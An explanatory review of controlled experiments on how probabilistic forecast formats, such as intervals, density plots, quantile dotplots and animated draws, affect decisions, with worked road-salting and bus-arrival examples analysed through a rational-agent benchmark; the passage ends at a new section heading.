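# How the visual format of a probabilistic forecast changes decisions, and what controlled experiments show

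## The display formats, and how to tell whether one helps a decision

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to a range of possible outcomes instead of naming a single one. Weather services, central banks and election modellers publish such forecasts, and doctors use them to explain the risks of a treatment. The same probabilities can be shown as a number, a bar, a curve, a field of dots or an animation. Because the format may change what people do, researchers in psychology, data visualisation and decision theory have run controlled experiments in which people see the same forecasts in different formats and then act on them. Judging such an experiment requires knowing what each format contains and having a standard for calling one decision better than another.

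### One forecast in several formats

A model forecasts tomorrow's low temperature as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 5°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. The standard deviation measures spread, and roughly two outcomes in three fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The person who looks after a car park cares mostly about ice, so they need to know the probability that the low is 0°C or less, which is 10.6% under this forecast.

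A *point estimate* gives the forecast as one number, such as "Low: 5°C". It takes little space and readers need no training to use it. But it doesn't show how far the outcome may differ from the forecast, so a night with almost no risk of ice and a night with a one-in-six chance of it can have the same label. In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) describe facing this problem while designing a bus-arrival app. Riders in a hurry want the single number, but if it is too prominent, they ignore the uncertainty beside it. The designers printed the number on top of the distribution so that anyone who looked at the number would also see the uncertainty.

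An *interval plot* marks a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Here the 95% interval runs from −2.8°C to 12.8°C, which shows that frost is possible but doesn't directly show how likely it is. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) point out in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* that no simple visual procedure turns an error bar into the probability of passing a threshold. Someone who knows that the forecast is normal can calculate it: the half-width of 7.8 degrees is 1.96 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 4 degrees. Zero is therefore 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, and a statistical table gives a probability of 10.6%. Few people will do this calculation when making a decision. The interval also leaves out the shape of the distribution, an objection that Piccolotto, Pahr and colleagues (2026) raise against bounds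 in general in *Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization With jk-Plots*.

Error bars are also ambiguous without a label, because the same mark can stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval. A 95% interval can be either a confidence interval, which shows how precise an estimate of a quantity such as a long-run average is, or a prediction interval, which gives a range for an individual outcome. Someone deciding about tomorrow needs the prediction interval.

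A *density plot* is a curve whose height shows how likely each temperature is relative to the others, so that areas under it represent probabilities. It shows the whole forecast, including the peak at 5°C, the even slopes and the thin tail below zero. But to recover the 10.6%, the reader has to judge what share of the total area lies in that tail, which Padilla, Kay and Hullman identify as the difficulty with the format in their handbook chapter *Uncertainty Visualization*. Density plots can also be hard to fit on small screens. The total area always equals one, so halving the standard deviation doubles the height of the peak, and the bus-app designers had to compress the curves for their most certain predictions to fit them into a row. Violin plots, which mirror the curve about its axis, and gradient plots, which replace height with darkness, contain the same information.

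A *cumulative plot* lets the reader read a probability from the height of a curve instead of judging an area. The height at each temperature is the probability that the low falls at or below it (in the complementary form, above it). At 0°C the height is 10.6%. The chance of a low between 0°C and 5°C is the difference between the heights at those temperatures, 50% minus 10.6%, or 39.4%. Typical values are harder to see. The median is where the curve crosses 50%, but nothing on the curve marks the mean. Kay and colleagues report that people in an early comparison by Ibrekk and Morgan found cumulative plots unfamiliar, needed training with them, and had particular trouble estimating means.

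A *bar chart of binned probabilities* divides the temperature scale into ranges and shows the probability of each as a bar. With cuts at 0°C, 5°C and 10°C, the bars stand at 10.6%, 39.4%, 39.4% and 10.6%. The first bar gives the probability of a temperature below freezing, but only because the designer put a cut at 0°C. If one bar covered −2°C to 2°C, readers couldn't tell how much of its probability was below freezing. Similarly, a gardener whose plants die at −3°C learns little from a bar labelled "below 0°C".

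The bus-app team invented the *quantile dotplot*. The designer divides the distribution into a fixed number of equally probable parts, places a dot in the middle of each, and stacks dots that lie close together. With 20 dots, each represents 5%. On this forecast two dots fall below zero, so the reader can count 2 in 20, or 10%. Readers often don't even need to count, because people recognise groups of up to about four objects at a glance, as Hullman notes in *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a blog post on what can go wrong with the format. Gaps between dots in the tails can mislead. Here the two lowest dots sit at about −2.8°C and −0.8°C with nothing between them, yet the low has a 5% chance of falling in that gap. A 20-dot plot is also coarse, and a risk below 2.5% gets no dot at all. A plot with 100 dots is finer, but its middle is too crowded for counting, and the viewer probably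 goes back to judging area.

A *hypothetical outcome plot* is an animation that shows one temperature drawn at random from the forecast, then replaces it with another draw after a fraction of a second (400 milliseconds in the original study). Roughly one frame in nine or ten shows a freezing night. Viewers need no statistical vocabulary and have no central value to fix on. The method also works for several uncertain quantities at once. If each frame shows the lows in two towns, viewers can see how often one town is colder than the other. They can also see any tendency of the two lows to rise and fall together, which separate error bars don't show.

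Hullman, Resnick and Adar named two drawbacks themselves. Viewers have to combine many frames in their heads, and they see only a finite sample. After 20 frames, or eight seconds, a viewer still has an 11% chance of having seen no freezing night. Participants in the 2015 study watched a median of 89 frames. Someone who watched that many here and counted perfectly would still typically miss the true 10.6% by around three percentage points. Padilla and colleagues also worry that, for hazards in which timing matters, viewers may mistake a string of alternative outcomes for a single event that unfolds over time.

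A *fan chart* shows a forecast over time as a line with shaded bands of stated probability around it. *How to Get Better at Embracing Unknowns* (Hullman and Christiansen, 2019) illustrates it with the Bank of England's well-known example. A *multiple-forecast display* puts several forecasts of the same quantity, whole or partly combined, on one chart. An *icon array* shows a single yes-or-no risk as a grid of small pictures, such as 100 nights with 11 of them coloured as icy. *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj, 2025) also lists boxplots, histograms and overlaid samples among the usual choices for one uncertain number. Hybrids, such as a density with an interval beneath it, are common.

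A reader who knows the forecast is normal, and who has perfect perception and unlimited patience, could work out the mean and standard deviation from the interval, the density, the cumulative plot or the animation. Those two numbers determine the whole distribution, so the four formats would be interchangeable for that reader. Any difference between them in practice comes from what people extract from each display and how they use it.

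### Reading, judging and choosing

Experiments on these formats measure at least three things, which authors do not always distinguish. One is how accurately people read a probability from the display. For example, an experimenter can ask "What is the chance that the low reaches 0°C?" and score each reply by its distance from the correct answer, 10.6%. The bus-app experiment tested this kind of reading by asking riders to report, on a slider from 0 to 100, the chance that a bus would arrive within some number of minutes.

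A judgement draws a conclusion from the reading, for instance that tonight is riskier than last night. The distinction between the two isn't sharp, since psychologists usually count probability estimates as judgements as well. A decision commits the person to something. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) lists four features of a decision: a choice that gives up the alternatives, an orientation to the future, an action, and a personal stake in what happens. The more of these a task has, the more it is a decision. In the paper's umbrella example, how likely heavy rain is this afternoon is a question about the forecast, but whether to carry the umbrella also depends on how big one's bag is, how heavy the umbrella is and how much one minds drizzle.

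A published study may call a task a decision when participants are only making a judgement about the data. Oral and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants played newspaper editors and "decided" on a headline about job growth, although their actual task was to judge a trend. They also cite a review which found that only 6% of quantitative evaluations of decision-support visualisation tools included a decision task.

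Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, puts the relation between reading and acting into the notation of decision theory. A person sees a chart *s* and forms a belief π(ω | *s*), the probability of each state of the world ω given the chart. The person then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

best action = the *a* that maximises Σ u(ω, *a*) × π(ω | *s*), summed over all states ω

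Here u(ω, *a*) is the value of action *a* if ω turns out to be true. According to Kale, visualisation research has mostly studied how people get from the chart to π, and much less how they use u to weigh actions. A study that measures only reading accuracy can therefore show that people understood the forecast, but not that they would act any better.

### Designs and estimates

In a *within-subject* or *paired* design, each participant uses every display, so researchers can compare each person with themselves. In the bus-app study, for example, each rider saw four displays once, in random order. In a *between-subject* design, each participant uses only one display, and researchers compare groups. Hullman, Resnick and Adar gave animations to 96 people, violin plots to another 96 and error bars to another 96.

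Either way, the result is an uncertain estimate of an effect, such as how many more points people earn with dots than with an interval. Bayesian analysts express the uncertainty as a *posterior distribution*, which gives the values the effect could have and their probabilities after a prior (what the analyst assumed beforehand) is updated with the data. Piccolotto and colleagues explain the idea with a coin tossed ten times. For each possible chance of heads, the analyst calculates how probable those ten results would be, then weights these numbers by the prior to form the posterior. A *credible interval* is a range that contains the effect with a stated probability, commonly 95%, under that distribution. In the framework that follows, prior and posterior instead refer to a decision-maker's beliefs about the weather before and after seeing a chart.

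### A scale for decisions

Suppose people using a display earn 94% of the best possible payoff. That is impressive if they would have earned 50% without any forecast, but nearly meaningless if they would have earned 93%. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate both reference points, the payoff without the forecast and the best possible payoff, by working out what an ideal decision-maker would earn on the same trials and with the same payoffs as the human participants.

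The experimenter first has to write down the possible states, the process that generates the trials, the available actions, and a *payoff rule* (also called a scoring rule) that assigns a number to each combination of action and state. Three quantities follow from these.

- The *rational baseline* is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how the trials are generated but does not see the display. It is what the best blind policy earns.
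- The *rational benchmark* is the expected payoff of the same decision-maker after seeing the most informative display in the study and updating by Bayes' rule.
- The *value of information* is the benchmark minus the baseline, and so the most that seeing any of the displays can add.

Each display also has its own ceiling, which is the payoff an ideal decision-maker would get from seeing only that display. If the ceiling is below the benchmark, the display omits information relevant to the decision. The display's *information loss* is this shortfall divided by the value of information.

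### The salting example

Wu and colleagues work through a hypothetical experiment on the car park. The mean forecast low is always 5°C. The standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees with equal chance, and changes from trial to trial. The participant either salts or does not, and the payoffs are these:

| | Low above 0°C | Low at or below 0°C |
|---|---|---|
| No salt | 0 | −100 |
| Salt | −10 | 0 |

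If *p* is the probability of freezing, leaving the surface bare has an expected payoff of −100*p*, and salting has one of −10(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 100*p* = 10 − 10*p*, which gives *p* = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Above that, salting has the higher expected payoff. The paper puts the threshold at 0.1, which would be right if salting had a payoff of −10 whether or not the surface froze. Under the stated payoffs, salting loses 10 only when the surface doesn't freeze, so the threshold is slightly lower. The difference doesn't affect the rest of the example, because none of its probabilities lies between 9.1% and 10%.

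| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Expected payoff without salt | Expected payoff with salt | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 | No salt |
| 3°C | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 | No salt |
| 4°C | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 | Salt |
| 5°C | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 | Salt |
| Not known | 7.96% | −7.96 | −9.20 | No salt |

The last row shows the result for a decision-maker without a display. Averaged over the four kinds of night, the chance of freezing is 7.96%, which is below the threshold, so the best policy without a display is never to salt. That policy earns −7.96, the rational baseline. A decision-maker who can see the spread salts on the two wider forecasts and earns −5.69, the average of −0.62, −4.78, −8.94 and −8.41. This is the rational benchmark. The value of information is the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 2.27 points per night.

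A display that only let people identify the widest forecast would deliver about four fifths of that value. Switching from bare ground to salt saves 7.45 points when the standard deviation is 5 but only 1.62 when it is 4, and on narrower forecasts the best choice does not change.

The point estimate is "5°C" on every trial, so it tells the ideal decision-maker nothing new. They still never salt and still earn −7.96, and the information loss is (−5.69 + 7.96)/2.27, or 100%. They can work out the standard deviation from the interval, gradient and animated displays in the example, so the information loss for those is zero. If an experiment of this kind found that people did better with intervals than with the mean alone, it would add little to this calculation, because people shown only the mean could beat the baseline only by luck. The result depends on this set-up. If the spread had stayed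 constant while the mean varied from night to night, the point estimate would have contained everything an ideal decision-maker needs.

Experimenters can do these calculations before recruiting participants, and the results can reveal a weak design. Wu and colleagues suppose that the experimenter pays $1 per trial plus one cent per point. The best strategy that ignores the display then earns 92.0 cents, and perfect use of the display earns 94.3 cents. Studying the chart therefore gains a participant at most 2.3 cents, or 2.5%, and someone facing dozens of trials might reasonably decide it isn't worth the effort. Well-regarded studies are open to the same criticism. In a bus-stop experiment that the team re-analysed, a fixed choice that ignored the display earned more than 90% of the optimum.

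Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experimenter should compare a choice with the best response to the information available, and should not mark it wrong because of how the simulated weather turned out. For example, if the standard deviation is 3, leaving the car park unsalted is correct, even though about one such night in 21 freezes and loses 100 points. Under the never-salt policy, the payoff of a single night has a standard deviation of about 27 points, twelve times the value of information, so scores based on realised outcomes would obscure the effect of a display unless there were very many trials.

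### Where people lose points

Participants usually fall short of the ceiling for their display, and the framework divides this shortfall in two using a *calibrated score*. To find this score, the analyst takes the record of what people did in each state and calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would have done knowing only those responses. If people responded differently on dangerous and safe nights, they picked up a difference, even if they acted on it badly.

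*Belief loss* is the payoff lost because people did not tell apart forecasts that call for different actions. It equals the display's ceiling minus the calibrated score. *Optimisation loss* is the payoff lost because people did not turn what they took from the display into the best action. It equals the calibrated score minus the score they earned. Both are expressed as shares of the value of information, and together with the information loss they add up to the whole gap between the participants and the benchmark.

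Four imaginary readers of the salting forecasts, each with a fixed habit, give the definitions some content.

| Habit | Score | Calibrated score | Belief loss | Optimisation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salts whenever the 95% interval crosses zero | −6.88 | −6.88 | 52% | 0% |
| Salts only on the widest forecast | −6.09 | −6.09 | 18% | 0% |
| Salts every night | −9.20 | −7.96 | 100% | 55% |
| Salts on the two narrow forecasts, not on the two wide ones | −11.47 | −5.69 | 0% | 255% |

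The interval-watcher loses about half the forecast's value because the interval already dips below zero when the standard deviation is 3, so this reader treats a 4.78% risk like a 15.87% one. The everyday salter's behaviour contains no information about the night, so the belief loss is 100%, and salting every night is also the worse of the two policies that ignore the forecast. The last reader gets the decision backwards, perhaps from mistaking a low, flat density curve for a low risk. This reader's score is far below the baseline, and that score alone can't rule out that the chart conveyed nothing. The calibrated score shows that the reader took in all the information but acted on it wrongly, a problem a designer would address differently from a chart that conveyed nothing.

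The reader who salts only on the widest forecast might read all four probabilities perfectly but refuse to spend money on a risk below 15%. The mistake would then be entirely one of choosing, but the method would count it as belief loss, because with only two possible answers the response to a 10.56% risk looks exactly like the response to a 0.62% one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend finer response options, or asking for probabilities directly. If this reader had also reported the four probabilities, the 18% would have been counted as optimisation loss. (Paying for such reports requires a *proper* scoring rule, under which an honest answer has the highest expected reward.) When Wu and colleagues re-analysed a fantasy-sports experiment, they found that probability reports contained more information than the reports' raw scores suggested.

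Optimisation loss still combines different problems. It includes losses from faulty updating of beliefs and from not knowing how often ice occurs, which many experiments do not tell their participants. Hullman, Kale and Hartline propose a finer division into losses from a wrong prior, from failing to extract the information, from updating badly and from choosing badly. Misunderstanding the task may contribute to all four. They leave open how to estimate each loss without bias. More immediately, they say experiments must give participants enough information to find the right answer in principle. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to have found flawed human behaviour, they judged that only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

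*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the framework outside chart research, using the same baseline, benchmark and value of information to evaluate explanations. The framework needs trials that differ from one another and an agreed way to score responses, so it can't be applied to a study in which everyone sees the same forecast once, or to one about how a chart makes people feel. It is also not a theory of how people decide, because its ideal decision-maker reads an interval and an animation equally well, with no penalty for time spent.

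Finally, Kale observes that studies which fully specify the decision problem mostly assign participants a utility function through instructions and bonuses, without investigating what those people actually prefer. More often, according to Kale, visualisation research leaves the utility function unspecified. Kale argues that a result from one setting is hard to apply to another unless researchers account for how utilities differ between the two. In the car park example, if needless salting cost 30 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 30/130, or 23%, and none of the four forecasts would reach it. The right policy would be never to salt, and the value of information would be zero for every display.

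## Whether to show more than a single number

In the car park example, the point estimate was 5°C every night, so it couldn't help anyone decide. Published forecasts are rarely so uninformative. A forecast low of 1°C usually means a higher risk of ice than one of 4°C, and most people know that forecasts can be wrong. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students how they had decided when to salt simulated roads. Those who went by the forecast temperature most often gave a cut-off of 34°F (about 1°C), two degrees Fahrenheit above freezing. In pilot tests for *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) found that some participants mistook a label marking a bus as late for a sign of how uncertain its arrival time was, and the team removed the labels.

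When a forecast shows only one number, readers guess at the uncertainty, and their guesses still affect their decisions. Two lines of experiments, one about icy roads and one about buses, test whether people decide better when the forecast shows the uncertainty.

### A sentence about the chance of ice

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues devised the road-salting game for *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (2006). Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington has since used versions of it. The title of Joslyn and LeClerc's 2012 paper gives their conclusion, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc's dissertation describes three experiments with the game in detail.

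The player manages a road maintenance company through a simulated winter. Each night the player pays $1,000 to salt the roads, or leaves them unsalted and pays a $6,000 penalty if the temperature falls to 32°F (0°C) or below. Unlike in the car park example, salting costs the same whether or not there is a freeze, so the threshold is 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%.

In the first experiment, 304 psychology students played 120 nights each. All of them read a sentence giving the expected low, and one group read nothing else. A second group also read the chance of freezing as a percentage ("20%"), and a third read it as a frequency (20 out of 100 "days like this"). The fourth group also got a recommendation to salt or not, which LeClerc's program worked out from the 16.7% threshold. On half the nights, the forecasts missed by 3.3°F on average. For the other half, LeClerc doubled the standard deviation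 of the possible temperatures but kept the same sequence of forecast lows. This raised the average chance of freezing from 25% to 36%, an increase students could not see from the expected low alone.

LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost, which is $1,000 for salting the roads and $6,000 times the chance of freezing for not salting them. The table shows results for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The two middle columns show how much the average nightly cost exceeded that of the best policy, and the last two show errors on nights close to the threshold.

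| Forecast | Excess cost, accurate forecasts | Excess cost, inaccurate forecasts | Left bare at 17–23% risk | Salted at 10–16% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 51% | 30% |
| With recommendation | $127 | $459 | 51% | 22% |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 65% | 10% |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 54% | 21% |

When forecasts were accurate, adding a probability cut the excess cost by about $50 a night. The best policy costs $924 a night, and the cheapest policy that ignores the forecast, salting every night, costs $1,000. The forecast is therefore worth up to $76 a night, and the $50 saving is nearly two thirds of that. But the students who saw percentages still spent about $1,015 a night, slightly more than they would have spent by salting every night.

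These students understood much of what they read. Those shown a percentage or a frequency salted on 16% of nights below the threshold and 77% of nights above it, against 26% and 70% for the other two groups. They mostly had trouble choosing the probability at which to start salting. In the percentage group, students who reported a cut-off gave 31% on average, nearly twice the correct value. Only two of the 155 people shown a probability in either form described anything like dividing the cost of salt by the penalty. In the framework's terms, much of their loss was optimisation loss.

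When the risk of ice was just high enough to justify salting the roads, the percentage group chose not to salt on 65% of nights, more often than people who had only the temperature. A 20% chance of ice apparently seems too small to spend money on. This is a drawback wherever people should act on a small risk, as with storm evacuations. Designers can't assume that adding a probability in these settings will lead more people to take precautions.

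The single number worked worst when the forecasts became less accurate. LeClerc compared 22 pairs of nights on which salting was the right choice both before and after the doubling. After it, people shown a probability salted on 72% of those nights, up from 64%, while people shown only the single number salted on 58%, down from 63%. The second group had seen the forecasts miss by more and apparently trusted them less, even though the larger spread had raised the risk and called for more caution.

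However, the other 134 students in the analysis saw the inaccurate forecasts first, and among them the format made no significant difference in either half of the game. Once the forecasts became accurate, all four groups had excess costs between $165 and $179. LeClerc interprets this as people losing trust early and not regaining it. The evidence that probabilities reduce the effect of inaccurate forecasts therefore comes from students who had seen accurate ones first.

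### Advice, pay and numeracy

An evacuation order tells people what to do, and LeClerc's first experiment tested that kind of advice. The recommendation was correct by the rules of the game every time, but students who had it did no better, statistically, than those with the temperature alone. The program recommended salt on 70% of the nights with accurate forecasts, and on most of those nights it didn't freeze. On average, students followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it. A second experiment explained the arithmetic to some students and the long-run benefit to others, but neither explanation reduced costs.

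Advice worked better when shown with a probability. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) compared the combination with advice alone and a probability alone, first among students and then in a broader sample recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table gives the average nightly cost with accurate forecasts in five experiments. Salting every night would again cost $1,000.

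| Experiment | People analysed | Temperature only | Advice | Percentage | Percentage and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeClerc, first | 150 | $1,064 | $1,051 | $1,015 | – |
| LeClerc, second | 164 | $1,094 | $1,082 | – | – |
| LeClerc, third | 170 | $1,121 | – | – | $1,034 |
| Grounds, students | 339 | $1,100 | $1,096 | $1,051 | $1,021 |
| Grounds, online | 695 | $1,053 | $1,032 | $1,020 | $1,012 |

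Showing the percentage instead of the temperature alone saved $49 in LeClerc's first experiment, $49 in Grounds's student sample and $32 online. These results agree well for studies of this kind. Adding advice to the percentage saved a further $30 among students and $8 online, but neither of these savings is among the significant differences Grounds reports. Every average in the table is above $1,000.

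How the researchers paid people may explain a little of this. LeClerc paid $1 for every $1,000 by which a player's final balance exceeded $24,000, the balance left after salting every night. A player who had salted every night until the last, when the chance of freezing was 20%, would get no bonus by salting again. Leaving the roads bare would give an 80% chance of earning $1 and no bonus if they froze, so the choice LeClerc counts as an error would earn the player more on average. Grounds's bonus also couldn't fall below zero. But payment can't be the main reason for the gambling, because people in an earlier online experiment by Grounds, who got a flat $1 however they played, also left the roads bare on 61% of nights just above the threshold. The payment also doesn't favour one format over another, since everyone in an experiment was paid under the same rules.

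That flat-fee experiment, which analysed 249 people, is the one in which the percentage brought no significant saving. Grounds suspects that without a bonus, participants had no reason to work through the extra information. This is plausible, but no experiment randomly assigned people to play with or without a bonus, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Even in this experiment, people shown a percentage distinguished safe from dangerous nights somewhat better than those without one.

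Many forecasters worry that probabilities will confuse people who are bad with numbers. Grounds measured numeracy with a seven-question test on probability. People with higher scores made better decisions with percentages in all three of Grounds's experiments, and mostly with the other formats too. When Grounds used numeracy as the only predictor, higher scores were associated with lower costs in every format of every experiment, except among students who saw only the temperature. So numeracy seems to help with the whole problem, including comparing a $1,000 cost with a $6,000 penalty, and not just with reading a percentage.

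Among people who got two or fewer questions right, Grounds found no significant difference between formats and concluded that probabilities neither helped nor harmed them. But the figures suggest that probabilities may have helped. In the larger online experiment, low scorers who saw a percentage spent $35 a night less than those who saw only the temperature, about the same gap as in the full sample. With only 237 low scorers across the four formats, a gap of that size could easily fall short of significance, and this one just did. For 59 people with no education beyond high school, the gap was a significant $81, though about fifteen people per format give only a rough estimate. Grounds had also excluded 106 participants who made too many mistakes on a separate reading task, and some of them may have been the people most likely to struggle.

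### Choosing when to leave for the bus

A forecast for road managers can give just the chance of freezing, because they all care about that event. But the probability a bus rider needs depends on when they plan to reach the stop and how much they would mind missing the bus. A designer who wants to show riders the uncertainty must either pick one probability for everyone or show the whole distribution.

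Fernandes and colleagues compared both approaches with the point estimate. They adapted the screen of OneBusAway, a real bus-arrival app, and recruited experienced workers on Mechanical Turk. Their analysis covers 408 people who completed at least 31 of 40 trials. Each person used one of ten displays throughout, so about 40 people saw each:

- the point estimate alone
- a sentence stating a time with a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would come then or later (three displays)
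- an interval plot with 50% and 95% ranges
- a density plot, and a density plot with the middle 50% marked
- quantile dotplots with 20 and with 50 dots
- a complementary cumulative plot, showing the chance that the bus hasn't come yet

The uncertainty displays came in versions with and without the most probable arrival time. Participants performed similarly with both in pilot tests, so the team pooled the two versions. This evidence suggests that a designer can keep the single number beside the distribution without making decisions worse.

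On each trial, participants saw a forecast and chose when to arrive at the stop, from 0 to 30 minutes ahead. The program then drew the bus's actual arrival time and reported whether they had caught it. Participants earned and lost coins, later converted to a cash bonus, under one of three scenarios. In the brunch scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. The festival scenario used 14 coins per minute for all three. In the museum scenario, they earned 8 coins per minute at the exhibit and 17 per minute back at home, and lost 17 per minute of waiting. The team set these values by asking ten regular riders how much money would compensate them for being late.

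Under the brunch payoffs, leaving a minute later is worth 22 coins if the rider still catches the bus: 8 for the extra television and 14 for the minute not spent waiting. Missing the bus costs about 420 coins for roughly another half hour at the stop, plus lost time at brunch. An extra minute at home is therefore worth it only if it adds less than about five percentage points to the chance of missing the bus, and the limit is lower once the rider counts the lost brunch time. The rider needs to find where the early tail of the distribution starts to thicken, which a point estimate doesn't show.

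Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by dividing its expected payoff, averaged over the possible bus arrival times, by the highest expected payoff available on that trial. They fitted a Bayesian model to the scores and compared the displays on the last trial, after people had had time to learn.

By the last trial, people using the 50-dot plot scored an average of 97% of optimal (95% credible interval 95% to 98%), 5 percentage points higher than with the point estimate (2 to 8). Each person's decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation in scores of 3 points (2 to 4), which was 4 points lower than with the point estimate (2 to 6). The model predicted that more than 95% of last-trial decisions with the 50-dot plot would earn at least 80% of the optimum, while many decisions with the point estimate, the interval plot or the 85% sentence would still earn less than 70%.

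The cumulative plot came second, even though earlier work had suggested that the public finds it hard to read, and the 20-dot plot came third. Among the sentences, the 99% version matched the 20-dot plot on average, with somewhat less consistent decisions, and the 60% version was close behind. People with the 85% sentence learned very little and did about as badly as those with the point estimate.

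Oddly, 60% and 99% both worked while 85% did not. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people read both 85% and 99% as "high chance", which would make them overconfident with 85%, and that 60% made them cautious. They also say there's no reason to expect the same order elsewhere. One sentence gives one point on the distribution, and whether that point is useful depends on the payoffs. With around 40 people per display, some of the pattern may also be due to chance.

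### A second look at the bus results

In their re-analysis of the experiment, Wu and colleagues calculated what a rider would earn by ignoring the display and always reaching the stop after the same number of minutes, chosen to maximise earnings. The table gives expected coins per trial and, for three of the ten displays, their rank among all ten in Wu and colleagues' comparison of average payoffs.

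| | Brunch | Festival | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed time (rational baseline) | 1,078.7 | 767.5 | 1,850.2 |
| Best use of the forecast (rational benchmark) | 1,171.8 | 852.0 | 1,919.4 |
| Value of information | 93.1 | 84.6 | 69.3 |
| Baseline as a share of the benchmark | 92.1% | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| Top-ranked display | 60% sentence | 60% sentence | 85% sentence |
| Rank of the 50-dot plot | 4th | 4th | 8th |
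| Rank of the cumulative plot | 6th | 5th | 2nd |

The baseline is so high because most of the coins come from time at the destination, and anyone who catches the bus collects all of those. In the museum scenario, that rider earns 2,040 coins (120 minutes at 17 coins per minute) however well they timed the walk to the stop. Adding another 1,000 coins to every trial would have moved the scores for all ten displays closer to 100% without changing any decisions.

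If performance is measured from the baseline instead of from zero, 97% of optimal would be about 62% of the value of information in the brunch scenario, 70% in the festival scenario and 17% in the museum scenario. These percentages show how much the scale matters, but they aren't estimates of the result in each scenario, because the 97% comes from a model that pools all three. The money at stake was also small. Over all 40 trials, perfect use of the forecast was worth about 6 cents more than the best fixed time in the brunch scenario, 28 cents more in the festival scenario and 4 cents more in the museum scenario.

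Wu and colleagues then separated the losses by cause and found that lack of information was hardly a factor. Every forecast in the experiment had a different central value, so an ideal rider who knew how the trials were generated could recover the whole distribution from the point estimate. The point estimate's information loss was therefore zero, compared with 5% to 7% for the 99% sentence. No real participant could have known at the start which distribution went with each value, so the result is little evidence of how useful a single number is to an ordinary rider. It does mean that any differences between the displays came from how people read and used them.

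Belief loss was moderate. People's choices reflected more than 60% of the available information in nearly every case, and more than 80% in the brunch scenario. The exception was the point estimate in the festival scenario, at 47%, while every other display in that scenario reached at least 65%. Wu and colleagues attribute more of the shortfall to optimisation loss, meaning that people responded to changes in the forecast but chose times that were systematically too early or too late for the payoffs. People shown intervals had the most trouble with this, and people shown cumulative or density plots consistently had little.

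The two analyses disagree about the 50-dot plot for several reasons. Fernandes and colleagues ranked the displays on the last trial, while Wu and colleagues averaged over all 40, which favours a display people understand straight away over one they have to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the original analysis the 50-dot plot was ahead from the start. Fernandes and colleagues also assumed that a display has the same advantage in every scenario, whereas Wu and colleagues ranked the displays separately in each. Finally, the original model predicts the ratio of expected to optimal payoff directly, while Wu and colleagues' model predicts the time a person will choose and then calculates what that choice would earn.

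The last and more troubling reason is that Wu and colleagues couldn't exactly reproduce the expected payoffs that Fernandes and colleagues had analysed, even with additional files from the original study. They describe the two sets as within 100 coins of each other. But 100 coins is more than the value of information in any of the three scenarios, so a discrepancy near that size could reorder the displays by itself. Neither ranking is reliable enough to justify choosing a 50-dot plot over a well-chosen sentence, or the reverse.

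The findings on the interval and cumulative plots hold up better. The interval plot did poorly in both analyses: it ranked eighth of ten on the last trial of the original, and in the museum scenario of the re-analysis its users earned slightly less than the best fixed time would have earned them. The cumulative plot did well in the original and had low optimisation loss in the re-analysis. The 5-point advantage makes the case against the point estimate look stronger than it is, but the point estimate did convey the least information in the festival scenario, where careful reading was worth the most money. That fits Grounds's suspicion that format matters more when people have a reason to study the forecast, although three scenarios that differ in several ways can't confirm it.

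Both lines of work support adding uncertainty to a single-number forecast. The support is stronger when the same event matters to everyone and a sentence can give its probability. The ice experiments made that comparison several times and found gains of similar size whenever people saw accurate forecasts first and could earn a bonus. In the bus experiment, some uncertainty displays did little better than the number alone, which shows that the display has to suit the decision. In both, people lost much of the forecast's value after reading it, by salting too late or leaving at the wrong time, and a clearer picture of the distribution may not fix that. The only remedy these experiments tried was putting advice next to the probability, and its extra benefit is still uncertain.

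None of the scores measures how people feel about the result. Fernandes and colleagues mention an experiment in which electric car drivers worried less about running out of charge when they saw the remaining range as a gradient than when they saw one number. But they also warn that a rider who has seen the odds and then misses the bus may feel partly to blame.

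## Choosing between intervals, densities, dotplots and animated draws

The bus experiment was too small to settle which way of drawing a distribution is best. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested interval plots, density plots, quantile dotplots and hypothetical outcome plots (animated draws), with about 155 people per format. On every trial, participants estimated a probability from the chart and made a decision for money. The format they read most accurately was not the one that led to the best decisions.

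### Paying for a better player

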